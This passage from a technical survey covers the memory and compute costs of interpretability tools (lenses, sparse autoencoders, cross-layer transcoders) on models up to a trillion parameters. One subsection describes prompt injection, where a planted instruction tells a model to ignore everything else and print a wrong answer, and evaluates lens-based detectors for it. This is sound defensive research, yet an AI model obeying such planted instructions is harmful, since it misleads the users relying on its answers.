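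Truncation cuts memory by 71% and adds little divergence at the last layer, but it raises the average divergence by 75%, so it suits work on late layers. The sampled version is better for comparing layers. It halves the memory and stays close to the full objective except at the last layer, where some of the gap is random variation between training runs. Sampling without the exact top words did much worse at that layer (0.194 with 512 samples).

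Both versions need a different set of rows from W for each token. Code that copies those rows can use more memory than it saves. For 8,192 tokens, 512 words per token and a width of 4,096, the copies take 68.7 GB, while the scores for the whole vocabulary take 4.2 GB. Pettyjohn and colleagues wrote a GPU routine that computes each score directly and uses at most 0.15 GB.

The lower-memory lenses also differ from full ones in finer details, such as the layer after which a lens's top word stops changing, and they differ more in a larger model. In GPT-2, the lower-memory lenses came within one layer of the full lens on 69–77% of examples. In Llama 3 8B they did so on 31–38%, and the full lens settled four or five layers earlier on average. A one-layer margin is stricter for Llama, which has 32 layers, than for GPT-2, which has 12, but a gap of four layers is still an eighth of Llama's depth.

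### Measured and projected memory at 70 billion parameters

Pettyjohn and colleagues trained the 482 lenses on 96 A100 cards with 40 GB each, which shared the weights of the 70B model. With rank-64 translators, they measured a peak of 35.5 GB per card using the full vocabulary and 34.7 GB using the sampled objective, a saving of 2%. So the low-rank translators made the run possible, and the sampled objective contributed almost nothing, as they acknowledge. Each card processed only 2,048 tokens at a time, for which the full-vocabulary comparison takes about 1.8 GB.

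The vocabulary method helps more with long texts. For Llama 3 8B, with two texts at a time on one 40 GB card, training on the full vocabulary took 24.4 GB at 1,024 tokens per text and 31.9 GB at 2,048, and ran out of memory at 4,096. The sampled version took 32.6 GB at 4,096 tokens. Every version failed at 8,192.

Of the 35.5 GB used in the 70B run, the lenses and their optimizer state take up 6.1 GB and the vocabulary 1.8 GB. The other 27.5 GB holds the card's share of the model, the recorded activations and some overhead. The activations alone would take 16 GB if the program kept all of them at 2 bytes per number (482 × 2,048 × 8,192 × 2). With lenses this small, recording activations is again the largest use of memory.

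The paper's two much bigger memory figures, 235 GB for the vocabulary comparison at 70B and 388 GB for full translators, are projections. The first assumes that the program processes 262,144 tokens at once, 128 times as many as each card handled in the real run. The second follows from the parameter count, and no run tested it. Pettyjohn and colleagues' conclusion that full translators can't be trained at 70B depends on their decision to keep a complete copy of the lenses and optimizer state on every card. Divided among 96 cards, 388 GB would be about 4 GB each, though the cards would have to communicate more. The 65B lenses from AlignmentResearch also suggest that full translators are feasible at this scale, at least with one per layer.

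The 70B training run took about 360 node-hours on nodes of four cards, or 1,440 GPU-hours. The 8B run took about 80 GPU-hours.

### Where a behaviour is readable and where it can be changed

Pettyjohn and colleagues used their lenses to repeat three earlier experiments.

One use of the lenses was to detect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants an instruction in the prompt, such as an order to ignore everything else and print a wrong answer. Belrose and colleagues had tracked the probability of each possible answer from layer to layer in Pythia 12B and flagged prompts whose path looked unusual. Their method worked almost perfectly on five of nine tasks. On those five, the OmniLens detectors reached an average AUROC of 0.997 in GPT-2, Llama 8B and Llama 70B. (AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random attacked prompt above a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.) But the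 logit lens, which needs no training, scored 0.995, 0.995 and 0.999. Over all ten tasks in the new study, the trained lens scored higher than the logit lens at 70B (0.889 to 0.862) but lower at 8B (0.893 to 0.920), so detecting prompt injection is a weak reason to train lenses.

The second experiment used questions that require two facts. The researchers ran one prompt that states the intermediate fact (Texas, for the Dallas question) and one that leaves it out. They then added the difference between the two activations to the residual stream at one layer while the model processed the second prompt. At the best layer and strength, this raised the probability of the right answer from 1.3% to 8.3% at 8B and from 2.9% to 14.6% at 70B. The lens only helps choose the layer. With the difference multiplied by four, the layer it chose achieved 61% of the largest possible gain at 8B and 82% at 70B,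 compared with 34% and 66% for the last layer. At normal strength, the last layer was best. The 70B test used 100 questions, and the lens picked the second-to-last of the 80 layers, so its advantage there is narrow. On a control set of easier questions, it picked the last layer, but layer 55 was best.

The claim about reading and intervening comes from the third experiment, on toxic text. The researchers decoded activations while the model read toxic prompts and counted toxic words among the top predictions. They then subtracted a direction associated with toxic words where the counts were highest, and scored the new output with a toxicity classifier. Earlier work had done this only for attention heads. In Llama 8B, MLP outputs showed the least toxicity through the lens, yet subtracting the direction there reduced toxic output by 34%, about three times the reduction from intervening only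 on heads. MLP inputs showed a lot of toxicity, but intervening there made the output more toxic.

Across the six kinds of reading point at 8B, the rank correlation between detected toxicity and the effect of intervening was −0.43. With only six items, unrelated rankings would give a correlation at least that strong about 40% of the time, so this doesn't show that readable places are generally worse targets. The MLP results support the weaker claim that readable places and good targets can differ, which also fits the finding in Gemma that "Texas" was readable at the last token but not used there. The best target also varied between models. In GPT-2 it was the input to attention, where the same intervention had almost no effect at 8B.

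Nobody has tested this at 70B, where Pettyjohn and colleagues examined only attention heads. The five most toxic heads carried about 10% of the detected signal at 70B, compared with 35% at 8B. Switching off the 15 highest-ranked heads reduced toxicity by 16.7% at 8B and by 4.1% at 70B. Switching off random heads at 70B reduced it by 0.5%. The 70B test used 40 prompts, and Pettyjohn and colleagues treat the gap between 4.1% and 0.5% as no difference.

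### Eight training steps at 405 billion parameters

Pettyjohn and colleagues also ran the training program on Llama 3.1 405B, using the same 96 cards. They placed one rank-64 lens on the residual stream at each of the 126 layers, with 266 million parameters in total, and scored only the top 256 words on texts of 256 tokens. Memory peaked at 37.1 GB per card. The loss fell from 57.6 to 40.2 over eight optimization steps, and then they stopped. The run shows that the software can load the model, split it across the cards and update the lenses. They didn't test whether the lenses decode anything useful, and eight steps of training give little reason to expect it. Each step covered 24,576 tokens and took about five and a half minutes, so the usual 65 million tokens would take around ten days at that rate.

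## Sparse autoencoders from Gemma to a trillion-parameter model

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) take far more memory to train than lenses. For a 70B model, an SAE with 262,144 features has 64 times as many parameters as a full-size lens, and it needs activations from billions of tokens instead of tens of millions. Researchers have trained one on a model with about a trillion parameters, but only for a single layer.

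### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE works on one activation vector h at a time. If h has d entries and the dictionary has M features, the encoder computes

z = σ(W_enc · h + b_enc)

and the decoder computes

rebuilt h = W_dec · z + b_dec

W_enc has one row per feature. Multiplying it by h gives each feature a score, and the function σ sets most of the scores to zero. W_dec has one column per feature. The decoder multiplies each active feature's column by that feature's value in z and adds up the results.

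Designs differ mainly in σ. Early SAEs kept every positive score and relied on the penalty on the sum of z to push most scores down to zero. This penalty also shrinks the values of the features that stay active, which makes the reconstruction worse. TopK SAEs keep the k highest scores and need no penalty, so their loss is simply ‖h − rebuilt h‖². JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each feature, set any score below it to zero, and minimise

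‖h − rebuilt h‖² + λ · (number of active features)

If five features score 4.0, 2.5, 0.3, 0.1 and −1.0, the early design keeps the first four, TopK with k = 2 keeps the first two, and JumpReLU with every threshold at 0.2 keeps the first three. Unlike TopK, JumpReLU can keep more features on some tokens than on others.

### Memory for training and for recorded activations

W_enc and W_dec each have M × d entries, so an SAE has about 2 · M · d parameters. Full-precision training takes 16 bytes per parameter: 4 for its value, 4 for its gradient and 8 for the two running averages that Adam, the usual training algorithm, stores as optimizer state. The table shows the totals for the widths of Gemma-2-2B (2,304) and Llama 70B (8,192).

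| Features | Width 2,304 | Width 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| 262,144 | 1.2 billion parameters, 19 GB | 4.3 billion parameters, 69 GB |
| 1,048,576 | 4.8 billion parameters, 77 GB | 17.2 billion parameters, 275 GB |

These figures exclude intermediate results. The encoder computes a score for every feature on every token, so a batch of 4,096 tokens and 262,144 features produces 1.07 billion scores, or 4.3 GB at 4 bytes each. Training usually needs several arrays of that size at once. Training an SAE with 262,144 features for a 70B model therefore doesn't fit on one 80 GB card in full precision, even if the model itself runs elsewhere.

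Activations can be stored on disk, but one layer of a 70B model takes 131 TB for 8 billion tokens at 2 bytes per number. Discarding each activation after use avoids this storage, but the model and the SAE then both need GPU memory at the same time, and the model must be run again for every new SAE.

### Larger models need larger dictionaries

Both requirements grow with the model's width, and also because an SAE for a larger model needs more features. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025, first released by OpenAI in 2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 Small and on a series of models that share GPT-4's architecture, up to GPT-4 itself. With 32 active features per token, SAEs for larger models needed more features to reach the same reconstruction error. Adding features also reduced the error more slowly in larger models.

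The second effect can matter a great deal. Suppose, using invented exponents, that the error is proportional to M^−0.1 in a small model and M^−0.05 in a large one. Cutting the error by 10% would then take 2.9 times as many features in the small model and 8.2 times as many in the large one. Gao and colleagues show the direction of the effect but don't give a formula that would predict the right dictionary size for, say, a 70B model.

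Larger dictionaries also need more training text. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed before the error stopped falling grew roughly as dictionary size to the power 0.65, so doubling the dictionary takes about 57% more tokens.

Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE, which had 16 million features, on GPT-4's activations for 40 billion tokens, taken from one layer five-sixths of the way up the model. GPT-4's width is not public, but at a width of 8,192 this SAE would have 275 billion parameters and need 4.4 TB of memory for training. They split it 512 ways and wrote GPU routines that skip the inactive features in most steps. The encoder still had to score every feature, and those scores took up much of the memory.

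A dictionary can also waste memory on dead features, which stop activating during training. The researchers found that up to 90% of features died in some tests without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in the 16-million-feature SAE by setting the encoder's initial weights to match the decoder's and training the dead features to predict what the live ones missed.

When Gao and colleagues replaced the layer's activations in GPT-4 with the SAE's reconstructions, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of its compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on a more common measure, which compares this drop in performance with the drop from setting the activations to zero. Zeroing the activations ruins the model's predictions, so even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. Most features in GPT-2 Small seemed interpretable, but many GPT-4 features also activated on text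 that didn't fit one clear concept. Gao and colleagues thought that better methods and larger dictionaries might fix this.

### Dictionaries for every layer of Gemma

OpenAI's SAE covered one layer of a private model, while Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) covers every layer of two smaller, open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It provides JumpReLU SAEs for three sites in each layer: the combined output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream after the MLP. The main release has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total. Counting versions with different numbers of active features, there are more than 2,000 SAEs. Each SAE was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens.

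Coverage was much thinner for the largest model, Gemma 2 27B. Its SAEs were trained on the residual stream of only three of the 46 layers, with one dictionary size of about 131,000 features.

The researchers stored about 20 pebibytes of activations (22.5 million GB) at 4 bytes per number. One site in one layer of the 9B model took about 100 TiB for 8 billion tokens. Running Gemma again for each SAE would have saved the space, but they calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days usually cost at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. Storing them also let the researchers retrain SAEs with settings they could not have chosen in advance.

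Reading the data back quickly enough was also difficult. An SAE has only two layers, so it processes its training data very fast. Eight of Google's TPUv3 chips could train an SAE with 131,000 features on 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds, or about 91,000 tokens per second. Training a single SAE for the 9B model therefore required reading more than 1 GiB per second from disk. Lieberum and colleagues set up shared servers that read each batch once and passed it to several SAEs training on the same site and layer.

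A second release in December 2025 extended full coverage to models with up to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports about 110 petabytes of stored data, nearly five times as much as for the first release, and over a trillion trained parameters. Gemma 3 comes in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The base and chat versions of all five have about 89 billion parameters in total, so the tools for studying the models have more than ten times as many parameters as the models do.

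*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for the same three sites as before. Every layer has dictionaries of about 16,000 and 262,000 features. Four layers, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of each model's depth, have a wider choice of sizes, up to a million features for the residual stream. The release also includes dictionaries that imitate the MLPs, but the cross-layer versions exist only for the two smallest models.

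McDougall and colleagues don't give token counts. They say training largely followed the first release, which suggests 4 to 16 billion tokens per SAE for the base models, but this is an inference. For the chat versions, they started from the finished base SAEs and trained them further on chat responses, which takes less training than starting from scratch.

Training and storing all this at 27 billion parameters doesn't show that the features are equally good at every size. To measure interpretability, McDougall and colleagues had a language model write an explanation of each feature from sample texts, then use the explanation to predict which other texts activate it. The scores they present come from the 1B model. Both papers note that researchers don't agree on a reliable measure of SAE quality. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* adds that the Google DeepMind team has given basic research on SAEs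 a lower priority, though it hopes the tools will be useful to others.

### Recording one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking

Goodfire, an interpretability company, has trained SAEs on much larger models. Its *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* introduced two SAEs for DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. In February 2026, its *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* described the same kind of work on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with about a trillion parameters.

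Goodfire recorded the residual stream at one layer for 3 billion tokens. The compressed recording was about 33 TB, or 11 KB per token. Each node of eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second, so ten nodes finished in six hours, or 480 GPU-hours. Goodfire's example of a simple approach runs at 100 tokens per second and would have taken almost a year.

To reach this speed, the engineers modified SGLang, an open-source program for serving a model to many users at once. They prepared all the text in advance, including the model's own responses, so the model could process many tokens of a text together instead of generating them one by one. Kimi K2 is too large for one GPU, so the eight GPUs in a node each compute part of every layer and then combine their results. Goodfire copied the vector just after the MLP added its output. By then the GPUs had combined their results, so the vector was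 already complete.

The main difficulty was saving the vectors without making the GPUs wait. Goodfire divided the transfer into three stages that run alongside the model:

1. The GPU copies the vectors into a reserved part of its own memory, called a staging buffer, and immediately continues with the model's computation. A copy within the GPU is very fast.
2. The program adds a short record to a queue in the computer's main memory. The record says where the vectors are, which text they came from, and how to tell when the first copy has finished. A separate process on the CPU waits for that signal, then copies the vectors into main memory. This part of main memory is "pinned", meaning that the operating system can't move it, so the GPU can transfer data there directly while it keeps computing.
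3. Another CPU process compresses the vectors and writes them to disk. SGLang mixes tokens from different texts in one batch and splits long texts into pieces, so this process also sorts the vectors by text and labels each with its position.

At 11 KB per token, each node produced about 154 MB of data per second, far less than the 25 GB per second assumed earlier for transfers from a GPU, partly because Goodfire recorded only one layer. Recording all the layers of a 60-layer model would produce about 9 GB per second on each node and 2,000 TB in total, and disk speed could then become the limit.

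Goodfire's recording was also small for a model of this size, at 3 billion tokens, and Goodfire calls it an initial pass. Lieberum and colleagues used at least 4 billion tokens for every SAE, including those for the 2B model. The results from GPT-4 suggest that a trillion-parameter model needs a larger dictionary and therefore more text.

There is little evidence about the quality of the resulting features. Goodfire shows pictures of some features and examples of steering, in which an engineer turns a feature up or down and the model's reasoning changes. The steering examples suggest that some features affect what the model does. But Goodfire gives no reconstruction error, share of dead features or interpretability scores, so readers can't compare this SAE with those for GPT-4 or Gemma. An SAE could have a few features that steer well and still miss most of what the layer represents.

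### Training with fewer bits

Storing the SAE's values in fewer bits lets a larger dictionary fit on the same GPU. Duan instead quantized the studied model and left the SAE unchanged. Goodfire's *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?* kept the studied model at 16 bits and compared eleven ways of training the SAE at lower precision. It tested one layer each of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-3B, using SAEs with 32,768 features, each trained on 500 million tokens.

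In separate measurements on an 80 GB H100, an SAE with 262,144 features for Gemma-2-2B took 49.57 GiB of memory in full precision (one GiB is about 1.07 GB). With 16-bit weights and 8-bit optimizer state, it took 22.46 GiB, and each training step was 1.41 times as fast.

More than half of the saving comes from the intermediate arrays. Parameter values, gradients and optimizer state take 16 bytes per parameter, which accounts for only 18 GiB of the original 49.57 GiB. The other 31.6 GiB equals about eight arrays of scores for 4,096 tokens. Goodfire discovered how much these arrays matter through a bug. At first, all eleven methods reached the same maximum dictionary size, because a few small quantities kept at 32 bits caused the software to convert the whole array of scores to 32 bits. Fixing this reduced peak memory from 42.72 to 22.46 GiB.

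On a standard benchmark of 113 classification tasks, 8-bit optimizer state lowered the AUROC of probes trained on the Gemma SAE's features by 0.0027, less than the variation between full-precision runs with different random seeds. The researchers also tested how well the SAEs reconstructed the first token of a sequence, which they had left out of training. Gemma's activations at this position are about 14 times as large as usual, and 8-bit optimizer state made the error there 23 times as large as in full precision.

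The table shows results for Gemma, with 16-bit weights in every row except the first.

| Optimizer state | Error on first tokens, relative to full precision | Peak memory with 1,048,576 features |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 1.00 | Does not fit |
| 16-bit | 1.22 | 54.4 GiB |
| 8-bit | 23.5 | 45.5 GiB |
| 8-bit with stochastic rounding | 2.10 | 45.5 GiB |
| 4-bit | 24.4 | 77.3 GiB |

Stochastic rounding rounds up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely. For example, 3.2 becomes 3 80% of the time and 4 the other 20%, so the average stays at 3.2. Ordinary rounding can erase a small change to a running average every time it occurs. Stochastic rounding removed most of the extra error and added about 1.6% to the training time. The 4-bit version needs more memory than the 8-bit one only because the software expands the whole optimizer state to 32 bits during each update.

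Sixteen-bit optimizer state looks safer for anyone studying unusual inputs, since it takes only about 9 GiB more than 8-bit at a million features. However, the 1.22 figure comes from a single run, and the penalty varies between models. In Qwen, where first-token activations are 55 times as large as usual, plain 8-bit state increased the error 5.6-fold. Users who never analyse first tokens would avoid this error, but special tokens later in the text had a similar one in Gemma (27-fold).

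JumpReLU SAEs, the kind in both Gemma Scope releases, had a different problem. In full precision, they used an average of 17 features per token. With 8-bit optimizer state and the same settings, they used 70, and with stochastic rounding, they used 86. The low precision rounded away most updates to the thresholds, so the thresholds stayed too low. Keeping the optimizer state for the thresholds in full precision nearly fixed this in a shorter test with one seed. This takes little memory because each feature has only one threshold.

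Recomputing intermediate results in blocks saves about half of the remaining memory. With both techniques, Goodfire trained an SAE with 1,048,576 features on one H100 that also held Gemma-2-2B, using 56.5 GiB. The run lasted 200 steps and shows only that training works at this size, because quality was tested only up to 524,288 features. At the width of a 70B model, an SAE with the same number of parameters would have about 295,000 features, and the model itself would need other GPUs. It is also unclear whether the errors on rare inputs would stay the same for a 70B model, since neither tested model has more than about 3 billion parameters.

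### Reusing a smaller set of activations

Activations also take up storage, which researchers can reduce by training on the same activations several times. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, tested how far this can go. Their main experiment used layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, with an average of 32 active features per token. In 96 runs, they trained SAEs of four sizes on 128 million, 640 million or 1.28 billion activations, counting repeats. They varied how many of these were unique, from every activation being new to a small set being used 128 times.

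Explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces, rose quickly as the set of unique activations grew, then levelled off. The table gives the smallest tested set that came within 0.005 of the best result when training used 1.28 billion activations in total, counting repeats. Storing 1.28 billion unique activations would take 9.54 TiB.

| Features | Unique activations | Passes | Storage |
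|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 20 million | 64 | 153 GiB |
| 32,000 | 40 million | 32 | 305 GiB |
| 64,000 | 80 million | 16 | 610 GiB |
| 128,000 | 160 million | 8 | 1.19 TiB |

Each doubling of the dictionary roughly doubled the number of unique activations it needed. Koriagin and colleagues describe the declining value of repetition with the formula

N_eff = U · [1 + R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

where U is the number of unique activations, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* controls how quickly repeats lose their value. N_eff is the number of fresh activations that would be equally useful. When R is small, repeats count almost as much as new activations. When R is large, N_eff approaches U · (1 + R*) and more repeats add almost nothing. In their simpler fit, R* is 13.7, so 64 passes over 20 million activations count as about 290 million fresh ones. This is enough for a small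 dictionary, whose size limits its accuracy more than the data does. A version of the formula in which R* falls as the dictionary grows fitted the results better.

The same levelling-off appeared at layers 5 and 25 of Llama, in Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and with TopK and JumpReLU SAEs. It also appeared with activations from mathematical text and Python code, though mathematics needed twice as many unique activations as code. In the Qwen3 test, which used dictionaries of 32,000 features, the best explained variance was 0.796 for the 1.7B model and 0.743 for the 8B model. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that the activations of larger models are harder to reconstruct with a dictionary of a given size.

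Other quality measures on Llama gave mostly similar results. At the recommended set sizes, interpretability scores stayed high and probes on the features were about as accurate as with more data. But the main grid used one run per setting, so some of the small differences between set sizes could be random.

Reusing data could still be a bad choice for rare features. An SAE can't learn a feature that never appears in its data, however many times it trains on that data. If a feature appears once in 10 million tokens and each token is an independent draw, a set of 20 million tokens would contain it twice on average, with a 14% chance of not containing it at all. A set of 1.28 billion would contain it about 128 times. Explained variance would barely fall if the SAE missed such a feature, because the feature contributes almost nothing to the average. Safety researchers may be looking for rare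 features, but Koriagin and colleagues did not test them separately.

The savings would probably also be smaller for the largest dictionaries. If the doubling pattern continued, an SAE with a million features would need at least 1.3 billion unique activations, about a twelfth of the 16 billion tokens that Lieberum and colleagues used at that size. Storing these activations for one layer of a 70B model would take 21 TB. For Kimi K2 Thinking, an eightfold reduction would cut Goodfire's recording from 33 TB to about 4 TB and its running time from six hours to 45 minutes. However, nobody has tested reuse on a model above 8 billion parameters.

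## Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs in small and production models

An SAE lists the features active at one layer but doesn't connect them to features in other layers. Researchers at Anthropic built cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) to trace those connections. A CLT's parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers, so groups outside Anthropic have mostly trained CLTs on very small models. Anthropic trained one on a small research model and another on its commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku, which allows some comparisons between the two models.

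### How a transcoder stands in for the MLPs

An SAE rebuilds the same vector that it reads. A transcoder reads the vector that enters an MLP and predicts the vector that comes out, so it imitates a computation. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, give each layer ℓ its own encoder, which computes feature values a from the residual stream x:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ · x_ℓ)

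The prediction for the MLP output at layer ℓ adds up contributions from the features of that layer and all earlier layers:

predicted y_ℓ = Σ over k ≤ ℓ of W_dec,k→ℓ · a_k

Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder has one encoder vector and a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to. In a 16-layer model, a feature in the first layer has 16 decoder vectors and a feature in the last layer has one.

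Training minimises the squared prediction error, summed over layers, plus a penalty on active features:

λ · Σ over features i of tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i‖ · a_i)

W_dec,i is the concatenation of all the feature's decoder vectors, and λ and c are hyperparameters. The tanh function rises quickly from zero and then levels off at 1, so increasing the value of an already strongly active feature adds almost nothing to the penalty. This makes the penalty close to a count of active features.

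Replacing the output of every MLP with the transcoder's prediction gives a replacement model. With 10 million features, the replacement for Anthropic's 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a replacement that differs from the original this often is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer.

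For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. They record the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's prediction, and add it back as a fixed error term. They also hold the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their values from the original run. The local model's output then matches the original exactly on that prompt. Its features affect each other only through additions and multiplications by fixed numbers, so a researcher can calculate exactly how much each feature contributes to another.

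### From features to an attribution graph

An attribution graph has four kinds of node: active features, the input tokens, the error terms, and the candidate output tokens. A feature active at three tokens counts as three nodes. For a source feature s at layer ℓ_s and a target feature t at a later layer ℓ_t, the weight of the edge is

A(s→t) = a_s · Σ over ℓ from ℓ_s to ℓ_t − 1 of (W_dec,s→ℓ)ᵀ · J_ℓ · W_enc,t

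The matrix J_ℓ describes how a vector written at layer ℓ reaches the target's layer and token, either directly through the residual stream or through the frozen attention heads. Each term measures how well the vector that the source s writes at one layer aligns with the vector that the target t reads.

Suppose s is in layer 3 and has a value of 2.0, and t is in layer 6. If the terms for layers 3, 4 and 5 are 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1, they sum to 0.6, and the edge has a weight of 2.0 × 0.6 = 1.2. The edges into t add up to the score that its encoder computes before applying the threshold. If that score is 1.5, the edge from s accounts for four-fifths of it.

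The program calculates all the edges into one target with one backward run through the frozen model. The number of backward runs therefore grows with the number of active features, which is about a hundred per token in the 18-layer model. Even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so researchers then prune the graph. They rescale the absolute weights of the edges into each node to sum to 1 and put them in a table A. Multiplying weights along a path gives the strength of that path, and the total over paths of every length is

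B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. They then group nodes with related meanings by hand and test the resulting explanation by changing features in the original model.

### Parameters that grow with the square of depth

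With L layers, F features per layer and width d, the encoders have L · F · d parameters. The first layer's features need L sets of decoder vectors, the second layer's need L − 1, and so on, for a total of L(L + 1)/2 sets. The whole transcoder has

F · d · [L + L(L + 1)/2]

parameters, ignoring small terms. A per-layer transcoder, whose features write only to their own layer, needs just 2 · F · d per layer, or 2 · F · d · L in total.

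The table uses 65,536 features per layer, and the last column assumes 16 bytes per parameter, as for full-precision SAE training.

| Model | Layers, width | Per-layer transcoders | CLT | Memory to train the CLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16, 2,048 | 4.3 billion | 20 billion | 0.33 TB |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32, 4,096 | 17 billion | 150 billion | 2.4 TB |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80, 8,192 | 86 billion | 1.8 trillion | 28.5 TB |

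For a model with L layers, a CLT has (L + 3)/4 times as many parameters as a set of per-layer transcoders, which is about 5 times as many at 16 layers and 21 times as many at 80. A CLT for the 70B model has 25 times as many parameters as the model itself, assuming a modest dictionary of 5.2 million features in total. With 30 million features, the number Anthropic used for Haiku, it would have about 10 trillion parameters.

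Researchers can train per-layer transcoders one at a time. At the 70B model's width, each has 1.07 billion parameters and needs 17 GB of memory to train, which fits on one GPU. All the parts of a cross-layer transcoder have to train together because features from many layers contribute to each prediction.

Ameisen and colleagues spread the features over many GPUs. Each GPU predicts every layer's MLP output using only its own features, and the GPUs then sum these partial predictions. They say a cross-layer transcoder needs the same computation per GPU as per-layer transcoders but L times as much communication, where L is the number of layers. For a 70B model and a batch of 4,096 tokens, each GPU's partial predictions take 5.4 GB at 2 bytes per number, and the GPUs have to combine them at every training step.

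Computing time is a smaller obstacle than memory. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features on Gemma 2 2B takes about 210 H100 hours for 1 billion tokens, and that training one with 5 million features on Gemma 2 9B takes 3,844 hours for 3 billion tokens. These estimates assume that the GPUs run at half their peak speed, and they roughly match the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. By the same rule, the CLT for the 70B model in the table would take about 18,000 H100 hours for 3 billion tokens. Its training state alone would fill 357 GPUs with 80 GB each, all linked by a fast network. At half their peak speed, those GPUs would finish in about two days, so the main obstacle is getting that many connected GPUs at once.

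### What per-layer transcoders lose

A model often strengthens the same information in one layer after another. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the 18-layer model's per-layer transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features. The CLT replaced them with features in layer 1 that write directly to later layers. The average path from input to output for this prompt had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Longer chains are harder to read, and a researcher can't trace a path back past a missing feature.

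Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) and per-layer transcoders can score almost the same on one measure and very differently on another. On one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues found that features and input tokens, as opposed to error terms, accounted for 80% of the important inputs to nodes with the CLT and 78% with per-layer transcoders. When they counted only influence that could be traced from the input tokens to the output, the figures were 61% and 37%. The gap is larger on the second measure because small errors at each step add up over a long path.

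The shorter paths may not be the ones the model uses. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph contained Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other over several layers. The CLT graph does not show this exchange, so it gives the wrong mechanism if the exchange also takes place in the original model. With equal training compute, Ameisen and colleagues found CLTs better on some measures and about equal on others, and they expect that groups could still get interesting results from per-layer transcoders.

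### Training a CLT on one eight-GPU machine

In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released an open-source program that trains CLTs and draws their graphs. They used 300 million tokens to train the 20-billion-parameter CLT in the table on Llama 3.2 1B, which took 17 hours on eight H100s. At full precision, the training state would take about 41 GB per card when split across the eight cards, so it fits on one machine. The run took 136 GPU-hours, almost seven times what the six-operations rule gives at half of peak speed. This suggests that Ameisen and colleagues' estimates for larger models are also optimistic for groups without Anthropic's engineering.

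Sparsity saves some of this time. At this dictionary size, when fewer than about 100 features are active per token, looking up and adding only their vectors is faster than multiplying by the whole decoder. The number of active features fell below 100 a third of the way through training, and the program then switched to the lookup method. The switch doesn't reduce the memory for parameters, since any feature may become active on the next token.

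A CLT also needs activations from every layer. Draye and colleagues stored them as 8-bit numbers and compressed the files, which they say reduced the recording from about 20 TB to about 4 TB, but their stated compression ratio of up to 3.6 would give about 5.5 TB. The 20 TB figure is also lower than expected, because training needs both the input and the output of each MLP. At 2 bytes per number, these would take 39 TB for 300 million tokens, while one vector per layer takes 19.7 TB. For a 70B model, the inputs and outputs would take 786 TB before compression.

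The 8-bit format introduced a reconstruction error of 12.5%, which is large compared with the 20–30% of the variation in MLP outputs that CLTs trained with the program fail to explain, though the two figures may not use exactly the same measure. A CLT trained on rounded activations partly learns to reproduce the rounding errors, so plain 16-bit storage would be safer for studying weak or rare features.

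Google DeepMind's CLTs cover only the 270M and 1B versions of Gemma 3 and have about 262,000 or 524,000 features. Its per-layer transcoders go up to the 27B version. That model has 62 layers, so a CLT for it would have 16 times as many parameters as per-layer transcoders with the same number of features.

McDougall and colleagues reduced the training time by building the CLTs from finished single-layer dictionaries. Simply joining those dictionaries would have repeated the same concept once for each layer, so they started with the earliest layer and, for each feature they took, excluded the most similar features in later layers. They also began training with many active features per token and lowered the number over 50,000 steps. On a prompt that asks the 1B chat model to complete an acronym, the CLT needed fewer nodes than per-layer transcoders to account for a given share of the influence,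 in line with Anthropic's result.

### Limits on the size of a graph

After training, long prompts make attribution graphs hard to compute. The CLT for Haiku has an average of 235 active features per token, so a 1,024-token prompt gives about 240,000 feature nodes. A table with an entry for every pair of nodes would take 232 GB at 4 bytes per entry, and each node also requires its own backward pass. One remedy is to start from the output, trace back only from the most influential nodes found so far, and stop at a set number of nodes.

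Many researchers use *circuit-tracer*, a library for openly available models that came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme and was announced in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). In *CodeCircuit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used it with per-layer transcoders on Gemma-2-2B-it to test whether a graph can reveal a mistake in a line of code as the model writes it. To fit the work on one GPU, they kept at most 8,192 feature nodes, traced back from at most ten candidate output tokens and skipped every prompt longer than 550 characters. A full table of the connections between 8,192 nodes takes only 268 MB.

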